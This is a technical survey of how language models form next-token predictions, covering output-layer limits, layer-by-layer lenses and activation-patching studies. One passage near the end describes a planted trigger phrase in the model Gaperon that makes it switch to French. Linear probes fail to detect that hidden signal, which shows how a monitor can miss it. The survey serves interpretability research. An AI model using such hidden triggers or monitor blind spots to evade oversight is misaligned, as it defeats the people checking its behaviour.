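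How serious the bottleneck looks also depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. The 2019 paper *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* notes that squared error in log-probabilities gives most weight to unlikely tokens. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, weights each token by its true probability, so errors on likely tokens matter more.

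### How much freedom the top tokens have

The bottleneck barely limits which token can be most likely or how probable it can be. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two-dimensional states are enough to match the top token and its probability as closely as desired, for any vocabulary size. To see why, suppose the rows are spaced evenly around a circle and z points along the desired token's row, which gives that token the highest logit. As z lengthens from zero, the token's probability rises smoothly from an equal share towards 1, passing through every value a top token can have. This argument assumes that z can have any length.

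*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to the m most likely tokens. It shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for fairly large values of m.

A harder requirement is that the model can split the probability equally among the tokens in every set of k, giving almost none to the rest. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that this requires d to be at least 2k, assuming a vocabulary larger than both d and 2k + 1. Their proof considers the polytope spanned by the rows, which is the many-dimensional version of a solid with flat sides. A set of tokens can share first place, with all others behind, exactly when their rows are the corners of one of its faces, counting edges and single corners as faces. Any two tokens can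 therefore share first place if the polytope is a tetrahedron, where an edge joins every pair of corners, but two tokens at opposite corners of a cube cannot, because no edge joins them. By a classical theorem, a polytope with more than d + 1 corners in d dimensions can have every set of k corners as a face only if k is at most d/2.

With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 2,048 tokens, far more than most contexts need. This limit assumes ideally placed rows and states of unlimited precision. Zucchet and colleagues also show that random rows tolerate small errors in the state if d is larger by a factor of about log(V/k), where V is the vocabulary size.

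### Tokens that can never win

Whether some final hidden state gives a token the highest logit depends on the unembedding rows, and in a trained model some tokens may have no such state. In the toy model, C's logit can never exceed all the others because C's row is a weighted average of the other rows. In any number of dimensions, if there are no biases, such a token's logit is the same weighted average of the other logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Geometrically, the token's row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Greedy decoding never chooses such a token except perhaps in a tie. Sampling can choose it, but with probability at most one half, because at least one other token is always at least as likely.

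Demeter and colleagues described this effect in small language models in 2020. Grivas and colleagues then checked 150 public models, using the reflection search and, where it failed, the exact linear programme. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never win, and neither did 130 of the 143 translation models. The other 13 did have such tokens, and all came from one collection with states of 512 numbers and an output bias. Most of the unreachable tokens were single characters or corrupted text that rarely occurs, and other tokens could usually replace them, so the researchers expected little effect on translation quality.

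Such tokens are rare partly because few points in a high-dimensional space lie inside the convex hull of the others. With 10,000 randomly drawn rows, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens once the states have more than about 30 dimensions. An experimenter who can set z directly could therefore give any token in the seven language models the highest score. However, the earlier layers may not produce the required state for any prompt.

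### The output layer during training

A model may be able to represent a distribution and still have trouble learning it. During training, the loss produces a gradient with one number per vocabulary token, indicating how that token's logit should change. To adjust the earlier layers, backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the unembedding matrix, which compresses it to d numbers per position. Godey and Artzi found that this step removes 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. This figure alone does not prove that training is inefficient, because the missing part consists of logit changes that no edit to the state could produce.

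Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. The experiments used eight models of about 2 billion parameters, with the same transformer layers but output matrices of ranks from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss after 700 million training tokens, whereas the lowest-rank model took about 11 billion. That is a 16-fold difference in speed, although the lowest-rank model could also represent fewer distributions.

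To separate the two effects, Godey and Artzi made an artificial language in which each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer with hidden states of 576 numbers can in principle predict this language almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. The model learned it with small vocabularies, but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried. Part of the failure may be due to having fewer examples of each symbol, because the amount of training text stayed the same. Each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary, but only about 300 times with the largest.

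## Reading the final position layer by layer

The token regions described in the last section apply to the hidden state after the final layer. At earlier layers, the state at the final position is unfinished, and the architecture gives no exact rule for turning it into tokens. Researchers still decode it, using maps called lenses, to follow how the prediction forms from layer to layer.

### Three lenses

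A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own output step to a state from an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(U · norm(h(n, ℓ)))

The result is the distribution the model would give if every layer after ℓ added nothing. The lens needs no fitting because it uses the model's own U and normalisation. For "The capital of France is", an experimenter can apply the lens to the state at " is" at every layer and find where " Paris" becomes the most likely next token. The method assumes that a direction in the residual stream has the same meaning at layer ℓ as at the output. This assumption is reasonable in the last layers, where little remains to be added, but poor in the early ones.

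In 2023, Belrose and colleagues added a learned correction for each layer and called the result the tuned lens:

p_ℓ = softmax(U · norm((I + A_ℓ) · h(n, ℓ) + b_ℓ))

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, A_ℓ is a learned square matrix, and b_ℓ is a learned vector. Setting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to zero gives the logit lens. Researchers fit them by running the model on ordinary text and minimising the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's real output. The lens's predictions can therefore depend on anything in the state that correlates with the output, even if the model doesn't use it.

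Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this training with a measurement of cause and effect. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the output vector changes when number j of the input vector changes very slightly. Their Jacobian lens averages these tables over many texts and uses the average in place of all the remaining layers:

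J_ℓ = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ)

p_ℓ = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ · h(n, ℓ)))

The average runs over prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. It includes effects that reach later tokens through attention, so the top words are those the state tends to make the model produce at some point, not necessarily next. The researchers fitted the lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data.

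The one-number stream from the discussion of linearity shows how the three lenses differ. The remaining layer adds any amount by which the stream exceeds 2, so a value of 1 stays at 1 and a value of 3 becomes 4. The logit lens ignores that layer and returns 1 and 3. The Jacobian lens multiplies by the average slope, which is 1.5 because the slope is 1 below the threshold and 2 above it, and returns 1.5 and 4.5. A tuned-lens correction can multiply by 1.5 and subtract 0.5, which gives exactly 1 and 4. It predicts the output best, but part of its accuracy comes from subtracting the same 0.5 for every input.

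### What the lenses recover

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave layers as percentages of the model's depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens returned mostly noise. From about 38% to 92%, it returned words related to what the model was computing, and in the last few layers it returned the next token. The researchers do not know whether the early states hold nothing that words could express or whether the lens fails there.

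The clearest example of a prediction forming is an arithmetic prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the final input position, the intermediate result 21 reached first place in the readout at around 71% of the depth, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to find an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them, and the tuned lens did worst overall. In one example, the model has to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red",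 but gave only word fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, because its training rewards guessing the output early rather than showing the intermediate step.

The lenses rank differently on how closely they match the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the closest at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was the furthest off through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. The best lens therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the output or to find the steps before it.

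The Jacobian lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, the matching row of U · J_ℓ, which can be used to test whether a readable concept affects the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps made the matching answer the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps were applied at every token position, so these results do not isolate the effect of editing the final one.

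An independent test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens. On 60 held-out prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This agrees with the results on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places further on, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose, since averaging over later positions should have helped there.

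The test was narrow. The lens was fitted on only 30 sequences, although refitting it on 150 changed little. The test also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. Neither measure covered intermediate concepts, where Gurnee and colleagues claim the advantage. They also leave open whether small models are organised internally like the large ones they studied.

### Three phases across depth

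*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* uses the tuned lens for a different purpose: to find which directions of the state carry the prediction and how those directions change with depth. The researchers trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on a corpus of 226 million tokens. They measured the states at all positions of a text. Because of the causal mask, each of these is the final-position state for the text up to that point.

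For each layer, the researchers took the directions on which the correction matrix A_ℓ acts most strongly. They then scored the overlap between the sets of directions at neighbouring layers, from 0 for sets at right angles to 1 for identical sets. In all eight models the score rose with depth, stayed roughly level, and fell again. The researchers split the profile at its two bends and obtained three phases:

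- In the first, which covers 19.8% of the layers on average, the states spread over more and more directions. The tuned lens already gave the model's eventual top token as its first choice at 28% to 33% of positions after layer 1, according to the results section (the introduction says about 20%). The logit lens managed about 1%.
- The second covers 59.0% of the layers. The spread stays stable while one candidate pulls ahead of the others, and the tuned lens's hit rate rises to about 56%. The logit lens remains at 3% to 10%.
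- In the third, 21.2% of the layers, the additions to the stream become up to ten times as large and concentrate on fewer directions. The logit lens's hit rate climbs to between 30% and 50%, which means that the winning token has moved into the form that the output step needs.

In deeper models, most of the extra layers go to the second phase. In the Qwen models, each additional layer lengthened the second phase by 0.89 layers and the first by 0.11, and left the third unchanged. In OLMo2, each additional layer lengthened the second phase by 0.62 layers, the first by 0.26 and the third by 0.11. The researchers conclude that larger models use their extra depth to choose between candidates.

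The number of phases partly results from the method, which looks for one bend in each half of the profile and so divides any curve with a single peak into three. The logit lens's rising hit rate is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on where the boundaries are, but it shows a gradual change.

The high hit rate after layer 1 also needs careful interpretation, because the state at that depth mostly encodes the current token, which alone is often a good clue to the next one, as " United" is to " States". Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's learned matrix had almost no effect, and the constant b_ℓ accounted for nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens. If the same is true of Qwen and OLMo2, the directions taken from A_ℓ in the first phase describe a very small correction. The study of Qwen and OLMo2 is also purely correlational,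 a limitation stated in the paper.

### Direction and length

The previous section showed that the final normalisation removes the state's length, so only its direction affects the logits. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked how far back through the layers this distinction between direction and length extends in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

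They collected sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, either 15 tokens long or 500 to 600, all ending in a full stop. At each layer, they measured the distance between the states of every pair of passages, both as an angle and as a straight-line distance, which also depends on the lengths of the state vectors. They then checked whether pairs with similar states also had similar next-token distributions.

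The answer depended on the token position. At the fourth token from the end, which differs from passage to passage, the angle was unrelated to the predictions in early layers but showed a clear positive relation in roughly the last third. The straight-line distance was not stably related to the predictions at any depth. At the closing full stop, which is the same in every passage, both measures tracked the predictions increasingly well with depth. Direction is therefore the better guide when the current tokens differ, and the two measures are about equally informative when the current token is fixed. In passages with shuffled words, the angle did not consistently track the predictions.

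Haim and McNamee conclude that direction encodes the prediction while length encodes information about the token and its context. Their evidence for the claim about length is indirect. Differences in length affect the straight-line distance and do not follow the prediction, which shows that length does not encode the prediction but does not establish what it encodes instead.

They also tested the idea by editing states, using 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". At each layer, they averaged the final-position states of all prompts for which the model predicted a given month. Adding the difference between two months' averages to the final-position state shifted the model's preference from one month to the other, mainly in the last third of the layers. Similar edits at the position of the starting month or the interval worked mainly in the first two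 thirds.

They then repeated the edits, changing either the direction or the length of the final-position state, but not both. Turning the state towards another month's average direction still worked in the late layers. Rescaling it to another month's average length had no effect at any layer. This is expected just before the output step, where normalisation cancels the change. It is more informative in earlier layers, because the state's length determines how much weight later additions carry. But the average lengths for different months may be similar, so the rescaling may have changed the state very little. The experiment also compared only the logits of the twelve months, so it does not show whether another word would have had a higher logit.

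### Tokens further ahead

A state at the final input position can also carry information about tokens after the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this information could be extracted from a single state in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts " New" and then " York", and the question is whether the state at " in" already contains " York".

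Their most successful method moves the state into another run. The researchers trained ten artificial input vectors to serve as a neutral prompt, placed the state from " in" at the last of these positions, and let the model continue. This method predicted the token after the next one correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for simple word-pair statistics and only slightly more than that for a linear map from the state.

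The 48% reflects more than the state alone, because the method also feeds the model the intervening token. When predicting " York", for example, the model has both the transplanted state and the word " New". The word-pair baseline accounts for much of the help from this extra token, but not all of it. The test set was also favourable, since it included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on the model's confidence in that token, ranging from 26% when the token's probability was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

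Information about the later token was easiest to extract around the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. This fits the architecture, because later positions cannot attend to the final hidden state, so anything useful to them must be present at a lower layer.

Gurnee and colleagues report a longer-range example in Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens already showed "fight" when the model was at the start of the second line and had not yet written any of it. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal states, the line ended with "morning light" instead, so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

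The Jacobian lens can only return single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". To capture longer expressions, the same team trained a second model to describe a state of Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. At most positions the phrases resembled the upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they more often described the situation. For instance, one phrase at the indentation before a faulty function's return statement was "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the rescaled states, so this method also leaves most of the state undescribed.

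### What the state holds and what the output reveals

The final-position state contains a great deal that the chosen token does not reveal. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in three models that accept images and text. Each model saw a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, to recover facts about the picture.

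They gave the probes different inputs. One was the whole state from which the model predicts its answer, taken at whichever layer worked best. Another was the tuned lens's logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer. The third was a selection of the highest logits from the real output. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial scenes with coloured shapes were as follows, with the last column giving the average error in the number of other objects in the picture:

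| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| State at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens logits for two tokens | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Top 2 output logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top 30 to 40 output logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Top 500 to 600 output logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

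Probes recover almost nothing about colour, size or the rest of the scene from the two logits that decide the answer. They recover the object's colour nearly as well from a few dozen logits as from the entire state. Some of this information comes from the question, which often includes the colour, but the probes also recover properties that were not in the question.

There are many more logits than numbers in the normalised final hidden state, so someone who knows U and sees every logit can normally solve for that state exactly. The experiment shows how few logits are enough to recover particular facts. This matters in practice because some commercial services show users the 20 most likely tokens with their scores. When Fedzechkina and colleagues limited the probes to 20 visible logits per query, the probes still identified the object's colour in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on how many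 tokens the probe covered.

### Readable words and used signals

A successful probe or lens readout shows that information is available in the state, but the model may not use it. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model Spanish passages that never named their language, along with various tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout about equally often for every task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the states across the question. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar over eight passages. The model thus used the readable word for some tasks but not others. In one of the editing experiments described later, it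 also doesn't use a readable "Texas".

A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must use some measure of the line's length. Yet number words were almost absent from the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words appeared at twenty positions in one such passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. For the line break, the model evidently uses the length in a form that the lens misses, much as probes miss the language-switching signal in one of the transplant experiments.

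## Transplant experiments that locate where the answer is held

Lenses and probes show what can be read from a state, but not whether the model uses that state. To test this, researchers overwrite the state during the forward pass and measure how the output changes. The most informative version replaces it with a state from a run on a different prompt. Vig and colleagues introduced this technique for language models in 2020, and most researchers now call it activation patching.

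### How activation patching works

The experimenter chooses two prompts that have different answers and, preferably, the same number of tokens. Suppose the donor is "The capital of Italy is" and the recipient is "The capital of France is". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the donor and save h(5, ℓ), the state at " is" after layer ℓ.
2. Run the model on the recipient as far as layer ℓ, then overwrite its h(5, ℓ) with the saved state.
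3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with those of the two unedited runs.

If the model now answers " Rome", the transplanted state was enough to change the answer. If it still answers " Paris", the later layers used information from other positions. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position shows where the answer can be changed.

Some studies count only the runs that give exactly the donor's answer. Others measure a recovery:

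recovery = (D_patched − D_recipient) / (D_donor − D_recipient)

Here D could be the logit of " Rome" minus the logit of " Paris". Suppose D is 5 in the donor run and −5 in the recipient run. A patch that raises D to 3 has a recovery of 0.8 and makes " Rome" more likely than " Paris". If the patch raises D only to −1, recovery is 0.4, but the model still answers " Paris", so a strict count would record no effect.

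Restoring a healthy state in a damaged run tests whether that state is sufficient for the answer, while putting a damaged state into a healthy run tests whether it is necessary. A null result can mislead in either case. For example, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention earlier work in which normally inactive backup components took over when researchers disabled another component.

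The architecture fixes the results at both ends of the network. With rotary embedding, transplanting h(5, 0) changes nothing, and transplanting h(5, L) gives exactly the donor's distribution. Replacing the states at all the earlier positions turns the recipient into the donor prompt if done at layer 0, and has no effect on the next token if done after the last layer. The handoff is the layer, somewhere between these ends, from which the answer depends on the final-position state and no longer on the earlier tokens' states.

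Suppose two prompts of equal length differ only at certain positions, and an experimenter replaces one prompt's keys and values at all those positions, in every layer, with those of the other prompt, the donor. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that every other position then has exactly the donor's states, so the model must give the donor's answer. This is true even of a network with random weights, so the success of such a swap is not evidence of what the model has learned.

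### Causal tracing and its two sites

Causal tracing was an influential early use of the method. Meng, Bau and colleagues applied it to factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), working mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the prediction wrong. In the third run, they added the same noise but restored one state to its clean value, then measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

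Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring single states had a strong effect at two sites. The late site, at the last token in the final layers, was unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. The early site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, was a new discovery. Restoring the single state there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

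MLPs mattered more at the early site, where their contributions restored up to 6.6 points compared with only 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the last token. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

This copying step can happen at different depths in the same model. The blog post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and found that information moved to the last token at different average depths for recalled facts and for memorised phrases.

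### Three-digit sums in Llama 3

The sharpest handoff found so far is in simple arithmetic. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied the 32-layer base model Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "Calculate: 423+158 = ". The model's tokeniser has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the model predicts the whole answer as one token. It gets about 99% of these sums right.

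Yan paired prompts with different sums, using only those that the model answered correctly. In one test, the transplant replaced only the final-position state. In the other, it replaced the states at all earlier positions and left the final one alone. A transplant succeeded only if the model gave exactly the donor's sum:

| Layer after which the transplant took place | Final position only | All earlier positions |
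|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | about 0% |

The second column of results makes the first more convincing. If the final-position state had carried only one of the donor's two numbers, the model might have added it to a number from the recipient and given a third sum, which both tests would have counted as a failure. One test or the other succeeded almost every time, so such mixtures must have been rare.

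A transplant does not show whether the model still needs attention in later layers, so Yan also set the output of every attention step to zero at all positions, from a chosen layer to the top, while keeping the MLPs. Accuracy fell to about 0% when attention was removed from layers 17 to 32, but stayed at 99.9% or more when it was removed only from layers 18 to 32. From layer 18 onwards, the model could evidently finish the sum using only the MLPs at the final position.

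The paper's text describes removal from layer 17 as harmless, which differs from its table by one layer. The table fits the transplant results better. The final-position state was useless after layer 16 and sufficient after layer 17, so attention in layer 17 must have brought in something essential. The discrepancy may arise because the paper numbers layers from 1 in its main text and from 0 in parts of its appendix.

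Yan also changed individual digits of the sum by editing the final-position state. The next section discusses targeted edits like this one.

### Waiting, transfer and computation

Yan's experiments don't show what the earlier positions do before the handoff. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, investigated this by removing as much computation as they could from Llama 3 8B while keeping its answers. They used sums such as "42 + 20 − 15", with numbers from 0 to 100 and single-token answers. Their reduced network has three stages:

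- In the first 15 layers, no position receives specific information from the others. The researchers replaced each state at the end of this stage with an average over many prompts that had the same token at that position but different numbers elsewhere. The averaged state at "42" still represents 42 and the type of task, but contains nothing about 20 or 15.
- In the next two layers, the last token can attend to every position. All other tokens attend only to themselves and to a special token that marks the beginning of the text.
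- In the remaining 15 layers, the last token also attends only to itself and the beginning marker.

The researchers kept the beginning marker visible because cutting attention to it ruined the model's performance. They scored the reduced network by its faithfulness, the fraction of problems solved by the full model that the reduced network also solved. The results for Llama 3 8B varied widely:

| Task | Accuracy of the full model | Faithfulness of the reduced network |
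|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A + B as a word problem about cookies | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| A + B as a line of Python code | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In the reduced network, the model can do all of the addition in A + B + C at the last token. This suggests that it does not add the first two numbers at an early position and pass on a subtotal. The low score on A − B + C is less informative, because the full model solves fewer than a third of those problems. Llama 3.1 8B solves 98% of them, and the same reduced network has a faithfulness of 0.967 in that model. Multiplication is a clearer exception, with a faithfulness of 0.710 in Llama 3 and 0.503 in Llama 3.1.

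The collapse on word problems and code shows that these prompts need more than the simple waiting stage. To process "Jane has 20 cookies", the model probably has to combine information from several words in its early layers, which the reduced network prevents. The final computation may still happen at the last token.

A reduced network could also work by a route that the full model doesn't normally use. To check this, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to all other tokens except the beginning marker in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking the first of the two transfer layers hurt performance on every task, and blocking the second hurt it on all but two. Only a few of the 64 attention heads in these layers carried the numbers. For A + B + C, the reduced network still had 95.5% accuracy after the researchers removed 59 heads, and three of the important heads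 each attended mainly to a different number.

These results fit Yan's well. Mamidanna and colleagues number layers from 0, so their transfer layers, 15 and 16, are the model's 16th and 17th layers. Yan also found that the 17th layer is the last where attention matters. The studies agree less about the 16th, since in Yan's experiments the earlier positions still fully controlled the answer after that layer. The studies used different prompts, and Yan's had larger numbers.

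Older models show a more gradual transfer. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, the best reduced networks needed seven or eight transfer layers and reached a faithfulness of only 0.44 to 0.79. These models were also poor at arithmetic to begin with, solving 13% to 58% of the problems.

At the handoff, the final-position state is enough to determine the sum, but the model has not necessarily finished computing it. When Mamidanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to this state in Llama 3 8B, the correct answer appeared reliably among the top three tokens only from around layer 24. Between the handoff and that layer, the state may contain the two numbers, an intermediate result, or the sum in a form that the output step cannot yet use.

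### Weekdays and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied this process in more detail by transplanting final-position states between calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B (layers are again numbered from 0). For example, the donor could be "What day is two days after Monday?" and the recipient "What day is five days after Thursday?" Without a transplant, the model should answer Wednesday to the donor question and Tuesday to the recipient question.

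When the transplant took place after layer 15, the model added the donor's two days to the recipient's Thursday and answered Saturday. Over many pairs, transplants at this layer produced such combined answers 81% of the time. From about layer 18, transplants gave the donor's own answer, Wednesday. The number of days evidently reaches the last position before the starting day does. Replacing the state at the starting day's position stopped working after layers 15 to 17, which fits this order. Results were similar for months and hours.

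A transplant at the final position can therefore carry only part of the problem, while the recipient supplies the rest. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a similar progression in a model that answers questions about pictures by giving a letter. Replacing the whole state at the prompt's colon in layers 23 to 29 transferred a pointer to the answer, with success peaking at 78.6% at layer 24. From layer 30, the replacement transferred the donor's letter itself.

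The weekday study covers one model and only questions that involve counting forwards, but it shows that the transfer to the last position also happens in prompts that aren't written as sums.

### Instructions and other tasks

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) tested tasks that involve no arithmetic. In one, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of one field. The donor and recipient prompts differ only in the keyword, "glyph" or "fruit". The other tasks ask who wanted to visit a certain place, or what the first or last letter of a word is. They used three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

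Replacing the states at the keyword in the early layers changed the answer, but past a certain depth it had almost no effect. The researchers call this depth the onset of the instruction. It varied between tasks and models, but was about the same when a prompt combined two of the tasks. As a control, they replaced the states at earlier tokens that were the same in both prompts. No answer changed, and none could have, because the causal mask makes those states identical in the two runs.

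In the 8-billion-parameter model, Pola and Balasubramanian also replaced the state at the last token. This had almost no effect before the onset and began to change answers shortly after it, as we would expect from a handoff, but it never changed as many answers as the early keyword transplants did. They conclude that the last token has a weaker, more compressed influence.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the architecture. Transplanting the final hidden state must reproduce the donor's next-token distribution, and so must transplanting the keyword's embedding when the prompts differ only in that keyword. The two curves should therefore reach the same maximum. The shortfall may come from technical details such as where the sweep ended or how the researchers scored words of more than one token. The delay between the two curves is better evidence that the handoff is gradual, because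 for several layers neither the keyword nor the last token controls the answer alone.

In other tasks, the transfer also happens over several layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) replaced the attention output at the last token, one layer at a time. Layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the largest effects, and the first 15 had none. On the comparison task in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), recovery at the last token rose most at layer 20, but only from 0.09 to 0.55. In Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, *MicroLens* (2026) places the transfer for a question about capitals precisely between layers 21 and 22.

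### A language switch that probes do not detect

The handoff can also happen very early. The model Gaperon, from the first section, has a harmless planted trigger, a fixed phrase that makes it continue in French when placed at the end of an English text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces this effect. The researchers measured the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. They added noise to the phrase's embeddings, then restored the clean final-position state at one layer at a time.

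Recovery rose smoothly between layers 3 and 7 of 32. Many attention heads contributed to the transfer, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. After layer 7, no single MLP strengthened the signal much until the last layer, where the MLP contributed about 63% of the total effect by turning the signal into high scores for French words.

The researchers also made the opposite change, putting a damaged final-position state into a run with the intact phrase. This stopped the switch at every layer. The result was inevitable at the start of the network, where the final position holds the last token of the phrase, and after the last layer, where it is the only source of the prediction. The result in the middle layers is more informative, because the phrase's other tokens were still intact and later attention could in principle have collected the signal from them again, but it did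 not.

Noise can also damage a model more generally. In six of ten examples, noisy embeddings made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the noise. The damaged state still removed about 95% of the effect, and the main conclusions stayed the same. However, recovery from restoring the final-position state after layer 3 was 47% with ordinary words, compared with 1% with noise. A measured handoff therefore depends partly on how the experimenter damages the input. This also applies to causal tracing, which uses the same kind of noise.

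Linear probes did not detect the coming switch to French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French sentences from English ones, and the probes correctly recognised ordinary French text throughout. On prompts with the trigger, they classified the final-position state as English in layers 17 to 26, although those layers carried the signal that would produce French. The classification returned to French only at the very end.

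The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers could find a stable French direction only in layers 0 to 5, and they acknowledge that the later layers have no clear axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. Even if the claim is wrong, the probes' failure shows that a monitor trained on ordinary French text can miss a signal that controls the output.

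### Which part of the state carries the answer

Replacing a whole state shows where a cause is located, but not which feature of the state is responsible, because the transplant moves all 4,096 numbers at once, with everything they encode about the donor prompt. For example, Yan's transplant after layer 17 would produce the donor's sum whether the state contained the sum itself or only the two numbers to be added.

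To narrow this down, researchers can replace only part of a state. For a direction v of length 1, the patched state is

h_patched = h_recipient + (v · h_donor − v · h_recipient) v

This patch gives the recipient the donor's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The same method works with several directions at once. Distributed alignment search, a common way to choose the directions, trains them so that the patch produces a desired answer.

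Feucht and colleagues used this method to study what Llama 3.1 8B holds at the last position for a question such as "What month is six months after August?". Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately by patching 8 to 16 directions. After that MLP, control over the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but patches could now transfer the result. They then moved part of this state into an ordinary addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14, which is six plus eight (August is the eighth month), and never answered with a month. The transfer worked more than 60% of the time, counting cases where the model gave the sum plus 100, such as 114. The state at this stage evidently holds an ordinary sum, which later layers convert into "February".

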